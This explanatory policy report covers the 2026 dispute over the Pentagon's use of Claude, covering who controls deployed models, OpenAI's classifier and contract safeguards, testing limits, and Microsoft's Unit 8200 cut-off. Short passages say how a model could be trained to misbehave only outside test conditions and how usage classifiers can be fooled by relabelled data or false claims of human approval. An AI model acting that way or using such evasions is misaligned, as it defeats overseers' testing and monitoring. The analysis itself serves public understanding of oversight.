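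That wording does not quite admit that Michael was wrong, but the court treated it as a concession because the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could affect a model already in use. The government also conceded that Claude, as a technology, was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, likewise describes the government as abandoning the claim about deployed models.

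A poisoned update is harder to rule out, since nobody can inspect a model that Anthropic hasn't built yet. But the Pentagon decides whether to install each update. AWS and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before the Pentagon approves it for operations. The testers give it prompts that imitate real work, then compare its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. The government did not explain to the court why the tests would miss a planted flaw, or claim that its own audit of the installed Claude had found tampering.

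Testing could still miss one, because testers see only how a model responds to the prompts they try, and a developer could train a model to misbehave only in conditions the testers are unlikely to reproduce. This is true of every developer's model, but the government singled out Anthropic because it no longer trusted the company. Anthropic's lawyers replied that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms. That is a good answer to the fear of secret sabotage, but it doesn't address the fear that Anthropic would openly train Claude to refuse certain work.

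### The developer's powers

Anthropic told the appeals court that it can influence the Pentagon's use of its models "only prior to operational deployment". Its influence before that point is still considerable, mostly through training.

Refusals that a model learns in training stay with it wherever it runs, including on a network with no outside connection. Judge Gregory Katsas described some of this training in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a September 2026 ruling by the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court. Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and to follow a written constitution that includes respect for individual privacy and political freedom. Katsas noted that such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. He wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that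 Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from the commercial model. Anthropic gives Claude Gov different guardrails. For instance, it trains Claude Gov to work with classified material that the commercial version may refuse to handle. An agency can therefore get a model that refuses less, but only with the developer's help.

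Anthropic can also offer the Pentagon a new version or withhold one. Withholding it would have little immediate effect because the installed model would keep working. Over time, though, the Pentagon would fall behind other users, and any weakness in its old version would remain.

Even if Anthropic ended its agreement with Palantir, the copy of the model in AWS's deployment account would keep running until somebody at AWS or the Pentagon removed it. Anthropic might be able to sue over the continued use, but a lawsuit would be too slow to affect a military operation. In practice, the Pentagon cancelled its agreement with Anthropic, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers.

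### The host's and the agency's powers

AWS has much of the technical power that the Pentagon feared Anthropic had. It runs the model, so it could stop the service or refuse to install a new version. In March the Pentagon told the court that it was working with cloud companies to ensure Anthropic's leaders could not make "unilateral changes" to Claude. If Ramasamy was right, Anthropic could not have made such changes anyway, but the precaution was still sensible because it involved the companies that could change the system.

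Palantir can also change how Claude behaves in Palantir's product without changing the model, by changing the instructions sent with each prompt or the data Claude can search. The Pentagon's tests of a new Claude model might not catch such a change if Palantir made it after the tests.

The agency can reject a new version, block its staff from using the model or order its removal, but it can't change what the model learned in training. If Claude refuses a task, the agency can rephrase the request, try another model or ask Anthropic for a different version.

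The table shows how control over Claude is divided on the Pentagon's classified systems. The host has its powers because it runs the model, but its contracts may restrict them.

| Action | Anthropic | AWS | The Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the refusals learned in training | Yes, by training a new model | No | No, but it can ask Anthropic |
| Install a new version | No, it can only supply one | Yes, with the Pentagon's approval | It approves or rejects the version |
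| Stop the installed model immediately | No | Yes | Yes, for its own users |
| Keep using the old version if Anthropic objects | Cannot prevent it technically | Can keep it running | Yes, while AWS keeps it running |

### Can an isolated developer enforce its rules?

The isolation that protects the Pentagon from interference also prevents Anthropic from enforcing its usage policy. In sworn evidence that Anthropic quoted to the appeals court, the company said it "cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems" on these deployments. If a military office used Claude to profile Americans in bulk, Anthropic would receive no alert and would probably learn of the breach only from a leak, a news report or a contractor's remark.

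According to Michael, an Anthropic executive once questioned Claude's use in a military operation while speaking to a company that supplies operational software to the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California could not tell from the record whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or had a moral or legal objection. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

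Michael nevertheless cited the incident as a reason for the supply-chain designation. The D.C. Circuit also gave it weight, describing a dispute that left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Asking questions is one of the few ways an isolated developer can check whether a customer is following its rules, and here the government treated a question as evidence of a security risk.

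A developer could rely on trained refusals instead, since they work without any access to the agency's systems. But a model often can't tell whether a request breaks the rules. An analyst who asks it to trace a phone's movements may have a warrant or may be spying on an ex-partner, and the prompt could look the same. Training Claude to refuse all such requests would block legitimate investigations, but if Anthropic trained it to accept them whenever the analyst claimed to have a warrant, an abuser could get access by lying.

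Training a model to refuse requests also carries a legal risk after the September ruling. The appeals court held that training restrictions into Claude counts as "manipulating" it under the supply-chain law, even without a bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The California court had ruled for Anthropic under a differently worded law. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

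A contractual limit can matter without a technical lock, which may be why the two sides fought so hard over limits Anthropic could not enforce. Anthropic had even offered, on March 4, to state in the contract that it had no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Google reportedly accepted very similar wording the following month. Many officials will follow a contract because they have signed it, and an employee who sees a breach can report it to an inspector general or Congress. For the Pentagon, the same limit could make a commander hesitate or leave a contractor worried about liability during an operation.

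The Pentagon could let someone check its use of Claude without giving that person control over the model. For example, an auditor with a security clearance could read the logs and report breaches but be unable to stop or change Claude. This would resolve the Pentagon's original objection about interference in operations, but not the objection that a private company should have no say over lawful military uses. The Pentagon might also refuse to show its prompts to anyone outside government.

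### Removing Claude from government systems

Civilian agencies cut off Claude quickly after President Trump's order of February 27. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately, and Anthropic's models were gone from the Treasury's systems by the end of the following week. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks. The Department of Health and Human Services told employees to work out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives.

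The Pentagon needed much longer. On March 5 its chief information officer gave every part of the department 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and networks. The instruction also covered defence contractors' work for the department.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. The military reportedly kept using Claude in that campaign. This did not break Hegseth's order, which required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months. Anthropic also offered to supply its models at nominal cost so that troops would not lose important tools during "major combat operations".

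The continued use weakens the Pentagon's claim that Claude was an urgent danger but doesn't disprove it. A commander might reasonably keep a tool he distrusts for a few months if losing it immediately would be worse. The government's adoption of a new Anthropic model during the same period is harder to explain. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos in April, according to news reports that the California court cited.

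Court orders complicated the removal. After the California court's injunction in March, the administration took steps to let government employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to WTOP's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026). The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from lawfully changing suppliers. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's other designation of Anthropic, so the department could continue removing Claude.

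Michael estimated that nine days after the original deadline, about a tenth of the classified work still had not moved to other models. In March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, had estimated that a replacement would take more than a month, but only for the operations in Iran, so the two estimates don't conflict. Together they suggest that the Pentagon could replace Claude in a few urgent uses much sooner than it could remove it everywhere.

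### Why a replacement takes time

Claude had become part of many military systems by the time Trump ordered its removal. Amodei wrote in February that the Pentagon and other national security agencies used Claude extensively for mission-critical work, including intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation. Switching it off could therefore stop other software that depended on it, so the Pentagon first needed a replacement that worked in the same places.

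Before an agency can use a replacement model on a classified network, the model has to be authorised and installed there, even if the agency already uses it for unclassified work. Officials may also need to reapprove the application if changing the model alters the application's security.

Engineers then have to connect the new model to the agency's software. In a system like Maven, that could mean rewriting the instructions Claude received, reconnecting databases and checking that other programs can still read the model's answers. Even a better model can cause problems if, for example, Claude always returned a list of locations in a certain format and its replacement adds a sentence of explanation. The mapping software that uses the list may then fail.

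Finally, the agency has to test the replacement on its own work. The earlier tests of Claude show which tasks to include, but not how another model will perform. At the appeals court hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A replacement that military staff have barely used is likely to be even less predictable to them at first. The Pentagon could have put troops at more risk by switching to an untested model than by keeping Claude for another month.

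Contractors have to do much of this work too, and they may not know everywhere they use Claude. One supplier might run it inside a product, while another might have used it to write the product's code. Trade associations told the California court that their members faced "a compliance crisis" over work that Claude had helped produce. Removing Claude from a product does not remove the code it has already written, and the associations said they had no clear guidance on what to do with such work.

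## What can the developer credibly promise about safety?

OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon for classified work on February 27, 2026, the day President Trump told agencies to stop using Claude. In a post the next day, OpenAI claimed the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It argued that other developers had relied mainly on usage policies, while OpenAI would keep control of working protections around its model.

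If that is right, OpenAI has solved the problem that left Anthropic unable to enforce its own rules. Four tests help to judge a safety promise, whoever makes it:

- Can the party see the use that the promise is about?
- Can it act on what it sees, soon enough to matter?
- Can anyone else check whether it is keeping the promise?
- What does it lose by failing?

Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance with Claude Gov did badly on most of these. The company could not see or block the Pentagon's prompts, and nobody outside government could check whether the Pentagon was complying. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. A breach could damage Anthropic's reputation only if somebody discovered it and made it public.

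### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI set three "red lines" for the Pentagon, ruling out the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. It listed as safeguards cloud-only deployment, a safety stack it runs itself, staff with security clearances, and limits in the contract. It also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all other developers.

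Critics doubted that the first version prevented surveillance, and Altman asked Emil Michael to rework it. The original text protected Americans' "private information", which would have left out location, browsing and financial records bought from data brokers, according to Axios' *Scoop*. On March 2, the two sides added wording about commercially acquired data, but they had not formally signed it when Axios reported the change. OpenAI's spokesperson said in September that the company's restrictions were in the signed agreement. He listed the three red lines but did not quote the March clauses.

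OpenAI's comparison with Anthropic is only partly fair. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi objected that Claude Gov also had trained refusals, classifiers that could block requests, and Anthropic engineers working with the customer. The later court record supports the claim about trained refusals but not the claim about classifiers blocking requests. OpenAI was therefore promising live enforcement on a classified network, which Anthropic did not have.

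### Cloud-only deployment

OpenAI agreed to run its models only in the cloud and not on "edge devices" (computers in the field, such as the one inside a drone). A weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself has to keep working when its connection drops, so OpenAI reasons that the model would need to run on board the weapon. It therefore concluded that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons under this contract.

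But a weapon can use a model that runs in the cloud. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes drones, of a kind already used in Ukraine, that make split-second judgements with a small vision model on a cheap onboard computer and do everything else in the cloud. Suppose a frontier model in a data centre ranks the vehicles in surveillance footage and sends the positions of the top twenty to a group of drones, which strike them without human approval. The model would have chosen the targets even though it ran only in the cloud.

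Anthropic had already turned down a similar compromise. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet summarising a report in The Atlantic, describes a proposal to keep Claude in the cloud, where it would analyse intelligence before operations but make no decisions to kill. Anthropic thought the boundary between cloud and edge was "less a wall and more of a gradient".

The restriction still has some value. A model in a distant data centre can't steer a drone whose link the enemy has jammed, and every request passes through servers where somebody can run a classifier. OpenAI can also keep this promise without monitoring anyone, because it only has to avoid supplying a version for field devices. The restriction excludes some weapons but not the drones in the example, so OpenAI would have to rely on its classifiers to stop those.

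### The safety stack and its classifiers

OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack and will not give the Pentagon a model with its guardrails off. The stack includes classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates, and OpenAI says these will let it "independently verify" that nobody is crossing the red lines.

A classifier can assess only the text and data it receives. Amodei made this argument in an internal memo that leaked in early March, writing that a model lacks the information to determine whether a human is in the loop, whether the data it analyses comes from Americans, or whether anyone consented to its use. He called such safeguards in military settings "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater", The Decoder reported. Amodei was attacking a rival hours after it had won the Pentagon's business, and Fortune (2026) reported that he later apologised for the memo, but his technical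 argument still deserves an answer.

He is right about many requests, though not all. Suppose an analyst uploads a table of phone locations and asks which phones stay overnight near a certain building. If the coordinates are in Ohio, a classifier can detect that the request concerns people in the United States. It can't determine whether a court approved the search, whether the owners are citizens, or who supplied the table. If the analyst replaces the coordinates with numbered place labels, the classifier can no longer identify the country either.

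Weapons pose the same difficulty. According to Transformer, a source who knew about the negotiations told The Verge that classifiers could not confirm whether a human had reviewed a decision to attack before the strike. An officer could write in the prompt that a person will approve every target, and the classifier could not check.

Even a small error rate also produces many false flags at military scale. Suppose staff send a million requests a day, of which 100 are forbidden surveillance. A classifier that catches 90% of the bad requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take more than 100 cleared reviewers working eight-hour days. OpenAI could make the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more forbidden requests. Automatically blocking every flagged request would stop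 thousands of legitimate tasks a day, some perhaps urgent.

OpenAI could detect misuse better by looking for patterns across many requests. Ten thousand similar questions about American neighbourhoods would be stronger evidence of misuse than one question about a building. But the public does not know whether the Pentagon lets OpenAI store and search classified prompts. On Bedrock, developers normally cannot access the accounts where their models run, so OpenAI would also need a special arrangement with AWS to run and update classifiers there.

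#### Who wins if the classifier blocks a lawful request

The contract lets the Pentagon use the model for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI claims full discretion over protections that may block some of those uses. Tillipman (2026), a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, asks in *Military AI Policy by Contract* which provision controls when the two conflict. She thinks Hegseth's January demand for models without usage-policy constraints suggests the Pentagon would say the lawful-purposes provision does.

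OpenAI has not published contract wording that grants it this discretion. The published passage allows lawful uses "consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI might argue that its safety stack is one of those protocols, but the Pentagon could cite "operational requirements" from the same sentence in response.

Altman's remarks to staff in early March suggest that he expected to rely on bargaining power as well as contractual rights. According to Tillipman, he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

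Even so, Tillipman (2026) argues in a separate paper that OpenAI's control over its cloud deployment and safety infrastructure could restrict the Pentagon more in practice than the express prohibitions Anthropic wanted. A classifier can block a request immediately, while enforcing a contract clause may take years. This advantage depends on OpenAI having the control it describes and being willing to use it against an important customer.

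### Cleared staff

People can notice things that a classifier can't detect. In addition to having engineers on site, OpenAI promised to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop". An engineer who sits with a targeting team may learn whether officers review the model's suggestions or approve them all in a few seconds.

According to The Intercept, the February 27 amendment allows OpenAI to send the engineers to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. Their job there is to help government employees install and use the system. That gives them a reason to be present, but it also makes them depend on the goodwill of the people they might have to report.

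OpenAI has not explained what "in the loop" means for its safety researchers. They might review individual flagged requests or only advise on the next version of a classifier. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". A cleared engineer could object to a use or report a suspected crime to an inspector general, but could not tell most colleagues about it. The dispute over an Anthropic executive's question about a military operation also gives cleared staff a reason to be careful about asking such questions.

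### What the contract limits mean

Under the March amendment, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Under a second clause, this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the purchase or use of commercially acquired personal data.

The word "intentionally" could exclude much of what worries critics. Laperruque (2026) explains in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* that under Executive Order 12333, a main legal basis for US intelligence gathering, agencies generally treat the collection of Americans' data as incidental, meaning that they target something else but expect the data to include some Americans. He cites US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were Americans, the military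 acquired location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to track any of them.

"Surveillance" is ambiguous too. Laperruque, a surveillance specialist at the Center for Democracy & Technology writing in his own name, notes that the government has long used the word for collecting data but not for searching data it already holds. OpenAI can reasonably answer that the second clause expressly covers the "use" of purchased data. But the clause covers that use only if it amounts to deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, terms OpenAI has not publicly defined.

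The March wording appears to forbid the search in the earlier example, where a Pentagon office buys phone records around a naval base. The office would be deliberately using purchased data to find out where Americans live. Its lawyers could argue that it was looking for one foreign spy and that everyone else's records were incidental. OpenAI would have the better argument, especially if the office asked for named Americans' addresses, but the Pentagon would be the first to decide whether the search was allowed.

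Tillipman makes a similar point about the opening words of the March clause, "consistent with applicable laws". They might reinforce the ban or limit it to surveillance that is already illegal. She thinks the structure of the agreement favours the narrower reading, which leaves interpretation to the government. Some of the government's interpretations are secret. According to Laperruque, the executive branch has never published its legal reasoning for buying location data without a warrant, although the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that electronic location tracking requires one. No independent court has reviewed the practice. OpenAI may therefore be unable to find out what the Pentagon thinks it has agreed to.

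The weapons clause is narrower than OpenAI's red line. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive does not ban such weapons. The limit on other high-stakes decisions likewise applies only where the rules already require human approval.

#### Whether later changes in the law count

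OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when the two signed it, even if the government later loosens them. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* quotes OpenAI's national security lead as saying the company intended this. According to the post's legal analysis, the existing laws have wide loopholes anyway, and the Pentagon can change many of the rules itself.

The published text only partly supports OpenAI's reading. It cites the version of the weapons directive dated January 25, 2023, but in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. If the update the president ordered in June requires less human control, the Pentagon could argue that the contract now does too. Another clause might set which version of the policy applies throughout the agreement, but OpenAI has not published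 one.

### Termination and the cost of failure

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon violated it. It would first have to discover the violation, possibly on a network where it can see little of how its models are used, and show that the use was "intentional" or otherwise broke the terms. If it terminated the contract and a court later found that unjustified, it might owe damages.

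OpenAI's right to leave also depends on the type of contract. Under ordinary federal procurement rules, Tillipman explains, a contractor in a dispute usually has to keep working and seek money afterwards. Those rules do not automatically apply to an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible form the Pentagon uses for prototypes. Under such an agreement, the parties have only the termination rights they negotiated. Tillipman did not know in March which type of contract OpenAI had. The papers released in September show that the classified deal expanded the July 2025 prototype agreement, so it is probably an other transaction agreement, as Anthropic's was.

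Even a clear right to terminate might not work in wartime. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready. By the time OpenAI could withdraw its model, the surveillance or the strike would already have happened.

The fear of losing customers and staff may constrain OpenAI more than the contract does. After the February announcement, hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. OpenAI agreed to new wording within days. But people were reacting to terms they could read, and they may never hear about a breach on a classified network. If OpenAI enforces its limits, the Pentagon will notice immediately and may turn to a competitor.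 OpenAI therefore has an incentive to make strong public promises but enforce them cautiously.

| Safeguard | Can OpenAI see the relevant use? | Can it act in time? | Can anyone else check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only deployment | It knows what it has supplied, but not what every connected system does | Yes, by not supplying a version for field devices | The host and the Pentagon |
| Classifiers | Partly, if it can read the results | Yes, unless the Pentagon can overrule a block | Nobody in public |
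| Cleared staff | Only the work near them | They can object but not decide | Inspectors or Congress, if staff report a problem |
| Contract limits | Only through the other safeguards | Usually after the event | The public has only extracts |
| Termination | Only through the other safeguards | Probably not | A withdrawal would be hard to hide |

### The contract papers released in September 2026

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped The Intercept sue for the Pentagon's contracts, has posted the documents on its website. They include some details that OpenAI left out.

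All four July 2025 agreements provide for the exchange of sensitive information. The Pentagon may brief the developers on missions and threats and give them datasets for testing models on military tasks. The developers agreed to forecast the risks of their future models and to take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. A developer that knows about a planned use can prepare a safeguard for it, even if it can't see the prompts later. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She wanted independent assessments instead.

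The "System Oversight" section of the February 27 amendment is fully redacted. Its heading could refer to OpenAI's monitoring of use or to the Pentagon's supervision of the model. The Intercept found no such section in the papers for Google or xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified contracts, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI negotiated better oversight than they did.

#### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

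A released contract version, labelled P00003, lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables. It defines them as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". According to Biddle, a separate document that both sides signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of an expanded P00003.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had never agreed to that language. He said the Pentagon proposed it in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

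When The Intercept asked whether the document was final, the Justice Department attorney representing the Pentagon first gave a different answer, confirming that it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after the outlet had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard that answer. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested there had been "stray voltage or wires crossing" and promised a full explanation, then stopped replying.

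Both accounts have decent evidence behind them. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. Those facts, the February 6 signature and the lawyer's first answer make a simple filing mistake less likely. But OpenAI's denial was specific and would be very damaging if the real contract contradicted it. OpenAI may have signed an early version on February 6 and replaced it on February 27. That would fit the Pentagon's reference to "active" contracts, but not OpenAI's statement that it never agreed to the wording. The February 27 version keeps the heading about mission models, but the government has redacted the text beneath it.

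Khlaaf thought "minimal refusal" probably meant few or no safeguards, but a less alarming reading is possible. The public version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritise drone strikes, and a military planner might reasonably want a model that will discuss them. OpenAI could train such a model to refuse less overall but still refuse requests for domestic surveillance. An instruction only to minimise refusals would not make that distinction, so OpenAI had good reason to reject it. If the final text lists refusals that must stay, publishing that list would support OpenAI's promise better than another denial.

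### What testing before deployment can show

The developer may not be able to monitor a model once a customer is using it, so testing it beforehand is the best chance to check it. OpenAI can measure how often a model refuses forbidden requests, how often it wrongly refuses permitted ones, and whether a classifier catches known examples of misuse. It can repeat these tests on each new version.

A model that passes every safety test can still fail many times in use. If it makes no mistakes on 3,000 independent test requests, testers can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 0.1%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. At a million requests a day, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 1,000 failures daily. The estimate also holds only if the test requests resemble real ones. But military staff will find uses that the testers did not think of, and some will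 rephrase a request after a refusal.

A test also cannot show what the customer will do with a correct answer. A model that identifies vehicles accurately will pass an accuracy test whether an officer later checks its list or sends it straight to a drone.

The public knows little about the testing done before the first agreements. DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon's AI office whether it had vetted the four developers' models before the July 2025 awards and did not get a full answer. Khlaaf argued that proper testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the award schedule allowed. She also pointed out that the Pentagon had recently halved its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, according to the AI Now Institute. The awards paid for prototypes, so the Pentagon could still test the models before using them in operations, as it later did with Claude. The cuts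 are a better reason for concern than the schedule, because the department needs experienced testers for every new version.

### Whether outside assessors can see government use

Anthropic and OpenAI now let outside evaluators examine their work from inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

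METR's staff at Anthropic almost certainly can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude on classified systems, because Anthropic's own employees can't. OpenAI may have more access to its own classified deployment, but its assessors would still need security clearances, a need to know and the Pentagon's permission. There is no public evidence that any of them has all three.

Assessors could still check some of what happens before deployment. They might compare the safety training of a government model with that of the commercial version, or find out whether OpenAI tested its surveillance classifier and how often it failed. Much of this work can be done without classified prompts. OpenAI would have to agree to include government models in the assessment, and it could still redact results it considered confidential.

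## What can the cloud host and the government customer credibly promise?

A cloud host can promise a lot about the security of the computers that run a model, and outsiders can check much of it, but it can promise far less about what the agency does with the model. The agency knows how it uses the model, but few people outside it can find out. So the four tests for OpenAI's promises (whether a party can see how the model is used, can act in time, can let others check, and would lose something by failing) give very different results for the host and the agency.

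### What security authorisation leaves out

FedRAMP takes its controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue, and the Pentagon adds more. For a hosted model, the important ones concern isolation (keeping one customer's data away from other customers and the internet), access (who can log in, and to what), logging (which account did what, and when) and integrity (whether anyone has altered the software). For the model itself, integrity mostly means the running copy is identical to the one the developer delivered.

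The host does well on all four tests here. It can see and repair its own systems. An accredited outside assessor tests those systems, and agencies can read the results. A host that failed badly could lose its authorisation and the government business that depends on it.

But somebody can misuse a system that passes every control. Suppose an analyst at the Pentagon office searches purchased phone records for a spy near a naval base. The analyst logs in with valid credentials, the data stays on the network, the log records the request, and nobody has tampered with the model. None of this shows whether the search is legal. If the model then gives the wrong house as the suspect's home, the log will record the answer accurately without showing that it is wrong. Integrity checks can also miss the error, because they detect changes to a model and not flaws it already had.

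Authorisation can still help indirectly. Access rules can restrict a sensitive search tool to a few trained people. Investigators also need logs, but on Bedrock the customer decides whether to record prompts, so AWS's authorisation does not guarantee that prompt logs exist.

The Pentagon's rules for AI coding tools treat security approval and reliability as separate questions. The rules took effect on September 8, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers of proprietary software may use only tools with the department's cybersecurity approval. They must still treat the tools' code as "unverified input", and a person must approve AI-generated changes to any function critical to safety or security. The tools must also let designated officials audit their use, and each team must record which models and versions it used. The rules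 cover only software development, but similar records for intelligence analysis would give an investigator much more evidence.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025, Microsoft switched off services for a unit of the Israeli Ministry of Defense after journalists reported that the unit was using Azure for mass surveillance. This is the best-documented case of a host enforcing its rules against a government customer. Microsoft had banned this use but could not directly see it. The case was mainly about stored phone calls, not a frontier model, but AWS could face the same problem with a US agency.

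The customer was Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit with a role similar to the NSA's. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with The Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Unit 8200 had previously stored the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. A separate area of Azure let it store the calls of millions of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said the archive's use had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

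#### What Microsoft could see

Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli military once. In May 2025, it announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms (Microsoft, 2025). It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government ran on other companies' clouds.

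The Guardian published its report on August 6. Nine days later, Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, because the report contained "additional and precise allegations". Neither Microsoft nor its lawyers opened the ministry's files, since Microsoft promises customers that it will not access their content in this type of investigation. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff on September 25 in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers relied on the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

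Those records supported parts of The Guardian's account, including evidence that the ministry used AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands. Storage figures alone could not have proved surveillance, because a large archive could also contain satellite images or medical scans. But once journalists had described an archive of intercepted calls in a Dutch data centre, Microsoft could check whether its records matched. Smith thanked The Guardian and said that some of its sources had information Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

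Some Microsoft employees may have known more than the company's records showed. According to +972 Magazine, a team of Microsoft engineers had worked with the unit since 2021, and some of them had served in the unit themselves. One intelligence source said the unit was not supposed to tell executives at the company's Israeli subsidiary exactly what the project was, but that the audio files and a shortage of server space made this "pretty clear". Microsoft said it had not known about the surveillance and denied that its leaders had supported the project.

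#### What it switched off

Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but kept the rest of its business with the ministry, including cybersecurity work. The unit appeared to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands before Microsoft acted, within days of the August article, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a republished Guardian report. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to AWS. Amazon did not respond to The Guardian's request for comment.

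Microsoft announced the cut-off 50 days after the first report, which gave the unit time to prepare. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites Israeli press reports in which military officials said they had backed up the data and lost no operational capability. The officials had a reason to play down the damage, but their account fits The Guardian's.

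#### What it could not check

Without opening the files, Microsoft could not confirm whether they contained intercepted calls, how many callers were civilians, or whether anyone had used the calls to choose targets. It also could not find out what the unit did with the data after moving it.

Microsoft also could not rely on the customer to fill these gaps. After +972 Magazine published its article, the Israeli military denied ever working with Microsoft on storing or processing data, although Microsoft had said in May that it provided the ministry with Azure cloud services.

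Covington's factual findings did not change after September, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Microsoft is strengthening its checks before it signs national security contracts and has given employees a way to report concerns anonymously. It is also reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries. The review could address a weakness, because an employee with a clearance may learn about a prohibited use and be legally barred from telling headquarters.

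The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* notes that the final report does not mention departures at Microsoft Israel. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that the subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, left after Microsoft's global management investigated its work with the ministry. Microsoft has published a summary of the investigation but not Covington's evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how much the subsidiary knew.

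The case therefore supports a narrow promise. A host can stop supplying a service once it has good evidence of misuse, but it may need someone else to find that evidence. Microsoft stopped supplying services even though it had estimated in internal documents that the partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. But it was also under pressure from employees and investors, so the case doesn't show what a host would do if nobody outside had heard of the misuse.

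### Could a host do the same to a US agency?

AWS's abuse detection on Bedrock can flag individual prompts, so AWS could detect some misuse of a frontier model that Microsoft could not have found in business records. But AWS has not published its review rules for classified regions.

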